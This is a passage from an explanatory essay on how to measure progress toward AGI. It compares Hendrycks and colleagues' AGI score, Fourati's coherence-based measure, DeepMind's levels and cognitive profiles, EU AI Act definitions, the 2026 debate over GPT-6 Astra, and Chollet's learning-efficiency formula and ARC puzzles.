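| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, finding a rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds or images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
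| Visual processing | Recognising and making pictures, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scheme describes tasks and gives examples, whereas MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks also worked on, is a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the questions. But two testers may well arrive at different scores for the same model, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

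Their end point is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. By their account, 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list. A graduate who has forgotten all of calculus would lose 2 points, and one with no sense of rhythm would lose 1. But the list leaves out physical skills, and its examples are all in English.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that a system has no ability. GPT-5 got none of the 2 points for visual reasoning. But *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay co-written by one of the people behind the definition, reports that GPT-5 scores 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-4o and an average of 88.9% for people. Testers apparently give no points for performance well below the human level, so a model can improve a great deal before its AGI score rises.

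The definition's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and no AGI score seems to have been published for a later model. In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. The debate that followed, covered in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, was largely about benchmark results, which can't fill in the table because they leave some domains untested. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026), the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient to call Astra an AGI, but distinguished abilities that nobody had tested from abilities that Astra lacked. Entering zeros for the untested domains would lose that distinction.

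### Recalculating GPT-5's score

GPT-5's 57% is the plain average of its scores in ten domains, each expressed as a percentage of the 10 points available. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0, 30, 40, 40, 40, 60, 70, 90, 100 and 100. Other reasonable ways to combine them give very different totals.

| Way of combining the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
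| Double weight for memory storage | 25% | 52% |
| One domain for long-term memory instead of two | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, language and mathematics only | 60% | 97% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, 40 and 60. Doubling the weight of memory storage adds another zero, so the total of 570 is divided by 11 instead of 10. The three domains in the fifth row most resemble older benchmarks such as MMLU, and GPT-5 scored close to the maximum on them. Both geometric means are 0% because each model scored zero in at least one domain.

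Changing the formula therefore changes the percentage but not the ranking of the two models. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, and people can accept the ranking without agreeing on how much each ability matters. The table can't settle a comparison between two systems that lead in different domains, because that ranking would depend on the weights.

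### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good it is at mathematics. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the domain scores. With p = 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down even further. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness.

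Suppose one system scores 90% and 10% in two domains, and another scores 50% in both.

| Average | System with 90% and 10% | System with 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (p = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| p = 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 30% | 50% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 18% | 50% |

Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one. In the example, this gives 31.5% for the uneven system and 50% for the even one. He stops at −1 because M_p approaches the lowest score as p falls, and a measure that depended only on that score would not reflect progress in other areas.

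Fourati's measure gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5 when applied to the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. He uses a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the published 57%, which makes little difference.

His main reason for penalizing weak domains is that abilities depend on one another. In studies of children, a limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning. He also compares intelligence to an engineered system whose weakest part limits the whole. The argument holds for work that needs all the abilities at once. For example, an assistant that forgets everything overnight can't manage a month-long project, even if it reasons perfectly.

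But GPT-5's scores are evidence against a strict dependence. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite a zero for memory storage, so it evidently didn't need to store new memories for those. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but that doesn't show that machines need the same combination of abilities.

The measure also depends heavily on a technical detail. M_p is zero for every p from −1 to 0 if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. With the scores in the table above and different replacements, the geometric mean would be 39% for one hundredth, 15% for one millionth and 4% for one trillionth. (These are fractions of a full score.)

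For the same reason, a tiny improvement can raise the score a lot. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 1%, the plain average would rise by a tenth of a point, while the coherence-based measure would rise from about 23% to 36%. Fourati himself shows that a rise from 0 to 30% would increase the measure substantially. He counts this as an advantage because it draws attention to the bottleneck, but it's an advantage only if the first 1% of memory is really worth that much.

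The strict averages also depend more than the plain one on how we divide the abilities. If we merge memory storage (0%) and retrieval (40%) into one domain scored at 20%, GPT-5's plain average rises from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%. Fourati divides more finely, applying geometric means to the narrower abilities within each domain. This lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, because the model scored zero on adaptation, which is worth only 1 of the domain's 10 points.

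As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This match is probably a coincidence. Astra has since scored 95% on the same puzzles, and getting better at one type of puzzle can't show that a model has become balanced across ten abilities.

Fourati also applied the measure to four models on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, a little below its plain average of 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, which lowers its harmonic mean from 28% to 11%. Most well-educated adults would also score close to zero on these problems, so the formula would rate them as badly unbalanced. Penalizing weak scores makes sense only when every benchmark tests something that a general system must be able to do. Fourati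 partly concedes this when he writes that the benchmarks must cover all the essential abilities.

### AlphaZero and GPT-3 on this scale

Nobody has published an AGI score for AlphaZero, but we can infer one from the scoring rules. Its chess network can't process text, images or audio, so it would get zero in nearly every domain. A generous tester might give it the single point for planning, which would bring its total to 1%.

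Ability above the level of a well-educated adult adds no points, so being far better than any human at chess would not raise a model's score. In mathematics, GPT-5 already had all 10 points, so Astra could not score higher by solving research-level problems. This cap is sensible for a measure of generality. Without it, a specialist could make up for its gaps with one extraordinary skill, as happened when we added 1,000 chess problems to MMLU.

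GPT-3 doesn't seem to have a published score either. It handled only text, so it would get nothing for vision, hearing or the 8 points of working memory that involve sounds or images, which leaves at most 72%. If it was no better than GPT-4 in any domain, it would score at most 27%. Its score would probably be a good deal lower, since it could hardly reverse the letters of a word and often failed at four-digit arithmetic.

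GPT-3 would therefore almost certainly rank above AlphaZero. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that matter in people, and a language model trained on human writing shares far more of them than a game-playing system does. The result shows which system is more like an educated person, but it would be less convincing as a ranking of all possible minds.

### Whether human abilities are the right categories for machines

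The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people's test results vary together, and models' results may vary differently. The four narrower abilities that Ilić and Gignac could not fit to language models came from this theory, so their result counts against using it to explain how language models work. The result matters less if the ten domains serve only as a checklist of what people can do, because a checklist doesn't have to match the system's internal structure.

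Even a checklist can count the same weakness several times. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they get the problems as written descriptions instead of pictures. With descriptions, they do better than most people. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for finding rules because of poor vision, for which it had already lost points under visual processing. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed in total, 16 were for vision, hearing, and working memory for sounds and images.

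Whether that is double counting depends on what the score is for. A person who can't see well is at a disadvantage in several kinds of task, and so is a model. But a single improvement in vision could add points in several domains and look like progress in several abilities.

The equal weights have no basis in the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose them to prioritise breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are simple and hard to adjust in favour of one system. But how much each ability counts still depends on how the ten domains were chosen. Splitting memory into three domains gives it 30% of the total, as much as knowledge, language and mathematics together.

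Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that any claim that a system is better than people depends on which people, which tasks, and how much access and effort the system gets. GPT-5, for example, was tested in a mode that adjusts thinking time automatically. A setting that always used more thinking time might have scored higher on reasoning and lower on speed.

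### Whether tools can stand in for memory

The zero for memory storage has the largest effect on GPT-5's total and is also the most disputable score. A model can keep a whole conversation or a large collection of documents in its input, and software can save notes and search them later. Some of the sample tasks, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day, look easy for a system like this.

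Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for methods that use a model's strength to hide a weakness. For example, long inputs can substitute for memory, but they take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for tasks that build up weeks of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. Searching the web can similarly hide a model's tendency to invent facts.

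People also use notebooks and calendars, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. However, they don't have to reread everything they have ever learned each morning. Someone who can't form new memories could keep appointments with a notebook but would have trouble becoming a better carpenter or getting to know a colleague. Notes can replace memory for facts much better than for skills, so the answer may differ between tasks in the domain.

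The software around a model can make a large difference to its performance within one session. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a later section covers, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that let it keep notes of its choice, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, as Diario TI reports. But the consulting firm Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that this learning "dies with the run", so it would not help Astra remember a user's preferences the following week, which is the sort of thing the memory storage domain tests.

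It seems fair to count any tool that comes with the system and to publish a second score without such tools. Tools that someone might build later shouldn't count. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd makes this point against people who think current models need only the right software around them to become AGI. He argues that if nobody has built that software, we don't have AGI yet, and that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' basic skills anyway.

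### Why 57% does not mean 57% of the work

Some points on an AGI score are much harder to gain than others. Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by the size of the advance each requires. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and accuracy. For memory storage, they think researchers need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. If they are right, 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points are fairly easy to gain, and the other 10 could take anything from a year to much longer. This forecast rests on the judgement of people close to the project, not on measurement.

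Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay's readers, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His 2028 date is close to what the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would give. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, the 38 points from 57% to 95% would take another 37 months, until September 2028.

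However, the trend is a poor guide to the last points. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and a model can gain those points only once. None came from memory storage. A system can reach 90% without any progress in that domain but not 95%, so the forecast depends on an ability that didn't measurably improve between the two scored models.

Percentages from different schemes are not comparable either. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, one commentator's personal tally, stood at 98% in July 2026. The latest advance on its list was a Google DeepMind system for controlling humanoid robots, which would add nothing to an AGI score because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. Aguilera Briones likewise describes three better-known proposals, the AGI score, DeepMind's levels of AGI and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, as "three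 quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity.

Fourati goes further and argues that a system that lacks an essential ability hasn't achieved any particular fraction of AGI and is only unevenly developed. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the total but warn that it can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

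## Levels, profiles and legal categories in place of a percentage

Some researchers avoid the argument over how to combine scores by sorting systems into levels or reporting a separate result for each ability. Lawmakers also have to distinguish general systems from narrow ones, but they need a yes-or-no answer rather than a measurement.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Its Google DeepMind team included Shane Legg, who had devised the universal measure with Hutter. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

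| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
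| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

AlphaZero is at the top of the narrow column, while the chatbots that followed GPT-3 are at the bottom of the general one. GPT-3 isn't in the table, but it would probably be at level 1 at best. The table is a more detailed version of the four cells in the first section, with a stated standard for each row. It doesn't show which system is closer to AGI, because it gives no way to compare moving up a row with moving across a column. To reach AGI, AlphaZero would have to become general, while a chatbot would have to get better at most of what it already does.

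The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. Suppose one adult in five plays chess, and a program beats everyone who doesn't play and 40% of those who do. It beats 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88% of all adults but is only at the 40th percentile of players, so it falls short of Competent.

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, chatbots were Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

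The rating depends on what "most" means. Suppose a system is Expert on two of ten tasks, Competent on four and Emerging on four. If "most" means more than half, the system is a Competent AGI, because it reaches at least that level on six tasks. If it means 90%, the system is only an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%. They don't specify the figure, which tasks to include, or whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. The levels avoid false precision, but applying them strictly requires the same choices as calculating an average.

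It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. Morris and colleagues think it is enough to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, since no fixed list could cover everything a general system might do.

How people use a system can also affect its level. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images.

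### Five degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, but their table has only two columns for it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels of generality above zero.

| Degree | What the system can do | Examples |
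|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks from several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

AlphaZero's chess network would be at G.1, but its training method would be at G.2, because it can learn three board games. Both count as narrow in the table by Morris and colleagues. GPT-3 would be at G.3 if we accept its results as good enough, since the definition requires a system to operate "successfully" in different domains. So these degrees don't completely separate generality from capability.

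The generality degree G.3 covers a wide range of systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign it to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, even though they rate the latter one degree higher on autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals.

The border between G.3 and G.4 depends on how we count domains. A system that succeeds in five domains out of ten hasn't mastered a majority, so it stays at G.3. If we merge two of the domains in which it fails, it succeeds in five out of nine and moves up to G.4 without having changed.

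### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a more detailed alternative that divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Burnell had earlier led the study that found three factors in language models' scores, and Legg and Morris also worked on the new framework.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing text, speech or actions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and switching between approaches. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

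In this method, testers first give the system many tasks for each of the ten faculties, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile and are not combined into a total.

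This sample includes people who lack the skill being tested, while *Levels of AGI* uses only adults who have it. If one person in five in the sample played chess, the program in the example above would be at the 88th percentile instead of the 40th. A percentile from one scheme therefore can't be used in the other.

Few people are above the median in all ten faculties, so a system with that profile is unlike the average adult. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have it. Human abilities tend to go together, however. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is near the usual figure for mental tests, the share would be one in 11. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses. By that standard, ten in 11 people would also have significant weaknesses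 under the same assumptions.

The framework also doesn't settle how to weight tasks, because each faculty's score combines several of them. Testers could average the task scores or use item response theory, as the Epoch index does. Burnell and colleagues leave the choice open but recommend reporting the uncertainty, since a system may give different answers to the same question and a test of one faculty may partly measure another.

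They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. These tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the result reflects its ability to search rather than its memory.

Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some work that most people can do, but say researchers still need to test this. They leave out physical senses such as touch in this first version. They also treat speed as a separate property, whereas the AGI score gives speed a tenth of the points.

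### First tests for the framework

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a complete profile of an actual model. The DeepMind paper profiles hypothetical systems, and when it appeared, half of the faculties had no good tests. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes to build tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

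One prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, which the blogger zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of its games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes halfway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

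Turn Bench includes 100 scenarios for each of eight variants, but zxsimon mentions only five human testers, who found the second set of games trivial. Five people are enough to show that a game isn't too hard for humans, but too few to provide the percentiles that a profile needs. Zxsimon also admits that success in these games may not carry over to real work.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the same five faculties with 524 items. In one task, which its developers built during the competition, a model chooses whether to answer a question, ask for a hint first, or decline. A correct answer earns full credit without a hint and half credit with one, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a quarter. A model with a 40% chance of being right should therefore ask for a hint only if the hint would raise that chance above 80%. The model's choices show whether it can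 act on an estimate of its own reliability, which is harder to fake than a stated level of confidence.

Other researchers have used the ten faculties without measuring a whole profile. *Gubernaut* (2026), for example, uses them as a checklist for what an add-on changes in an AI agent.

As with the domains of the AGI score, human categories may not suit machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that machines' abilities are grouped differently from ours. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data.

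The models' strengths differed from people's. When repeating nine digits in order, models were right 75% of the time and people 33%. When repeating three digits backwards, models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. The digits stayed in the models' input, so these results don't measure how much a model can remember. But they show that a test designed for people can group tasks under one label even when some are easy for a model and others are hard.

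Hou and colleagues then sorted the tests into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition, and tried to predict the scores of model families they had left out of the calculation. They predicted each score from the model's general level on the other 12 tests and its results on tests from the same group. Using these groups was not reliably better than using random groups of the same sizes. If the same is true of DeepMind's faculties, a memory score would add little to what a model's general level already predicts about its performance on other memory tasks. But Hou and colleagues used different groups and included none of the leading commercial models, so their result is a reason to question the usefulness of DeepMind's faculties but doesn't disprove it.

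### Ranking systems without a total

A profile can still rank two systems if one is at least as good as the other in every faculty. GPT-5, for example, is at least as good as GPT-4 in every domain of the AGI score. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 matches or beats the other on all five tests compared earlier, so those tests don't rank them this way.

Clear rankings become rarer as a profile gets more detailed. If two systems were equally likely to lead in each of ten faculties, and each result were independent, the chance that one system would lead in all ten would be 1 in 512. Leaving the other pairs unranked is reasonable, but anyone choosing between two such systems will then need to decide which faculties matter most.

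AlphaZero and GPT-3 might also be impossible to rank. AlphaZero's chess network can't take most of the tests, so it would be ranked below everyone in the human sample on those. But if chess had enough weight in problem solving, the network would score higher than GPT-3 in that area, and neither system would be ahead in every area.

Levels give some very different systems the same label. Systems at the 51st and 89th percentiles are both Competent, while one at the 90th is an Expert. A small measurement error can change a system's label, but only near the border between two levels.

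### How European Union law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't set a minimum for either breadth or competence. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

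Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3's took about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³

GPT-3 meets both criteria. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimated that training GPT-3 took about twice as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, also above the threshold. But AlphaGo Zero fails the output criterion because it can only produce Go moves and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero's networks fail it for the same reason, however much computation they used.

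The guidelines allow exceptions because neither criterion measures generality directly. A very large model that only turns speech into text would meet both but still be narrow. A broad model could fall below the threshold if better methods reduced the compute needed to train it.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that the Act's idea of generality, which they interpret as the variety of a system's purposes, is ambiguous. When a language model translates messages on a social network, its purpose could be social media, translation or next-token prediction. The model looks very general if its purpose is social media, but basic encryption software would then look even more general. If its purpose is next-token prediction, it has only one. The Act's reference to "distinct tasks" raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide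 when two tasks are distinct.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They remark that by that standard, Google's advertising software would be more general than a language model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, with each function it offers counting roughly as one task. This is easier to check but a poor measure for language models. GPT-3 would count as highly specialised if it were offered through a single function that continues a text, while a word processor with a hundred menu commands would count as general. They accept that their definition isn't fully rigorous. Their main aim is to defend specialised systems, which they consider easier to specify and make secure.

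### The AGI claims of September 2026

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested all these categories in practice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

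Levels are useful because they show how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Some researchers argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, which Morris and colleagues treat as a claim about level 1. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, which Morris and colleagues place at level 4. Astra could easily meet the first definition but not the second.

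Published benchmark scores aren't enough to determine Astra's level. It completed 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that doesn't mean it outperformed 57.9% of skilled adults. Astra would be above the median if a typical skilled adult completed 40% of the tasks, but below it if they completed 80%. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the game levels, but these games are only one kind of task.

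Level names can also mislead. Forrester calls Astra a "competent" AGI, meaning a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use the same word for a much higher standard, matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. For both, the Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also included ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would consider success on at least eight of them strong evidence of generality.

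The share of these tests that nobody has run on Astra would be a poor measure of how far it is from AGI, because that share depends on which tests are listed. The AGI Society's list includes driving a car and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills. Leaving these tests out would lower the share without any new evidence about Astra.

The comparison also must not credit Astra with the achievements of OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

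Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". A large set of tests could still settle narrower claims. For example, to show that Astra is a Competent AGI, researchers would have to choose a broad set of non-physical tasks, decide how many it must pass, and then compare it with skilled adults.

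## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Comparing a system with skilled adults shows how well it does a task, but not how much practice it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that a measure of intelligence must account for that practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In his view, skill at a task shows little about generality, because developers can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

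### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can build knowledge of a task into a program, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess. They can also give it unlimited practice. In Chollet's example, a program stores a good response to every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well, but its stored responses wouldn't help it play a different game.

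When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer a more general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. We can't infer this about a machine if programmers built in its chess skill or if it learned from millions of games. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play when it beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

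AlphaZero's chess network trained on 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, so AlphaZero had about 300 times as much practice. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because AlphaZero also ended up much stronger than any person. Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill and comparing how much experience each learner needs to reach it. AlphaZero must have needed far fewer than 44 million games to pass the level of an ordinary club player.

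GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. Someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in 219 million, about a thousandth as many. But GPT-3 learned translation, trivia, arithmetic and much else from its text, whereas AlphaZero learned only chess from its chess games. The total amount of training is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently a system learned any one task.

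### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula deals with this by counting only information that is relevant to the task. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Several of the terms refer to the solution, the shortest program that does the task at the required level. As in universal intelligence, the length of the shortest program that produces something measures how much information it contains.

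- The average runs over a chosen scope of tasks. For each task, θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required level, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.
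- GD is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning the task.
- E is experience, the relevant information that was new to the system during training, divided by the length of the solution.

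A task has some generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits its training examples isn't enough for new ones. Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so the short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both. If the next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true", the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly.

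Suppose three systems learn the same task to the same level, and the solution is 1,000 bits long. For simplicity, suppose also that each system always succeeds and that ω and θ are both 1.

The fast learner starts with 200 relevant bits and learns the other 800 the first time it sees them. The slow learner also starts with 200, but it has to see the other 800 ten times. The formula counts each repetition because the information is still new to the system, so the slow learner's experience comes to 8,000 bits. The third system has a lower generalisation difficulty because its developers built in 800 bits, and it quickly learns the remaining 200.

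| System | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.06 |
| System with built-in knowledge | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A test of finished skill would give all three systems the same score, but Chollet's formula puts the fast learner far ahead.

AlphaZero resembles the slow learner in this example. GPT-3 resembles the system with built-in knowledge when it translates French, because its parameters already contain a lot of French. If it uses a made-up word correctly after seeing one definition, it's closer to the fast learner. Its knowledge of law barely lowers its measured efficiency in either case, because the formula counts only relevant knowledge.

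These comparisons must stay informal because nobody can calculate the terms, which, like universal intelligence, depend on shortest programs. Nobody knows what share of a translator's solution is in GPT-3's parameters, either. Chollet therefore advises comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge. AlphaZero and GPT-3 don't meet either condition.

We could still choose a scope and give each system zero for every task it can't learn, but then the ranking would depend on which tasks we chose and on the values ω. Chollet accepts this. He thinks every measure of intelligence needs a particular scope, and he chooses tasks that matter to people.

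### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet couldn't calculate the formula, so he built a test meant to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1) has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so a system has little to practise on. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as basic geometry, small numbers and the idea that objects persist.

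In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a version reduced to a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

> R . . . . B → . . . . R B
>
> B . . . R . → B R . . . .
>
> . B . . . R → ?

The answer is ". B R . . .". The first example also fits the rule "move the red square to the right until something stops it", but the second example rules that out. In the real puzzles, grids can be as large as 30 by 30 with ten colours, and there are 3.3 examples on average. The test-taker has to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and gets no credit unless every cell is right.

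AlphaZero's chess network cannot take such a puzzle as input. GPT-3 could if the colours were written as numbers. A typical grid has about 90 cells, so three pairs of example grids and a test grid come to about 630 numbers, which fit into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens. Grids of the maximum size would come to 6,300 numbers, which is far too many to fit.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text have done badly on ARC-AGI-1, including the latest ones as of March 2026. Chollet co-founded the organisation, which runs the tests and competitions. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In Chollet's terms, much of that skill came from knowledge the developers had built in.

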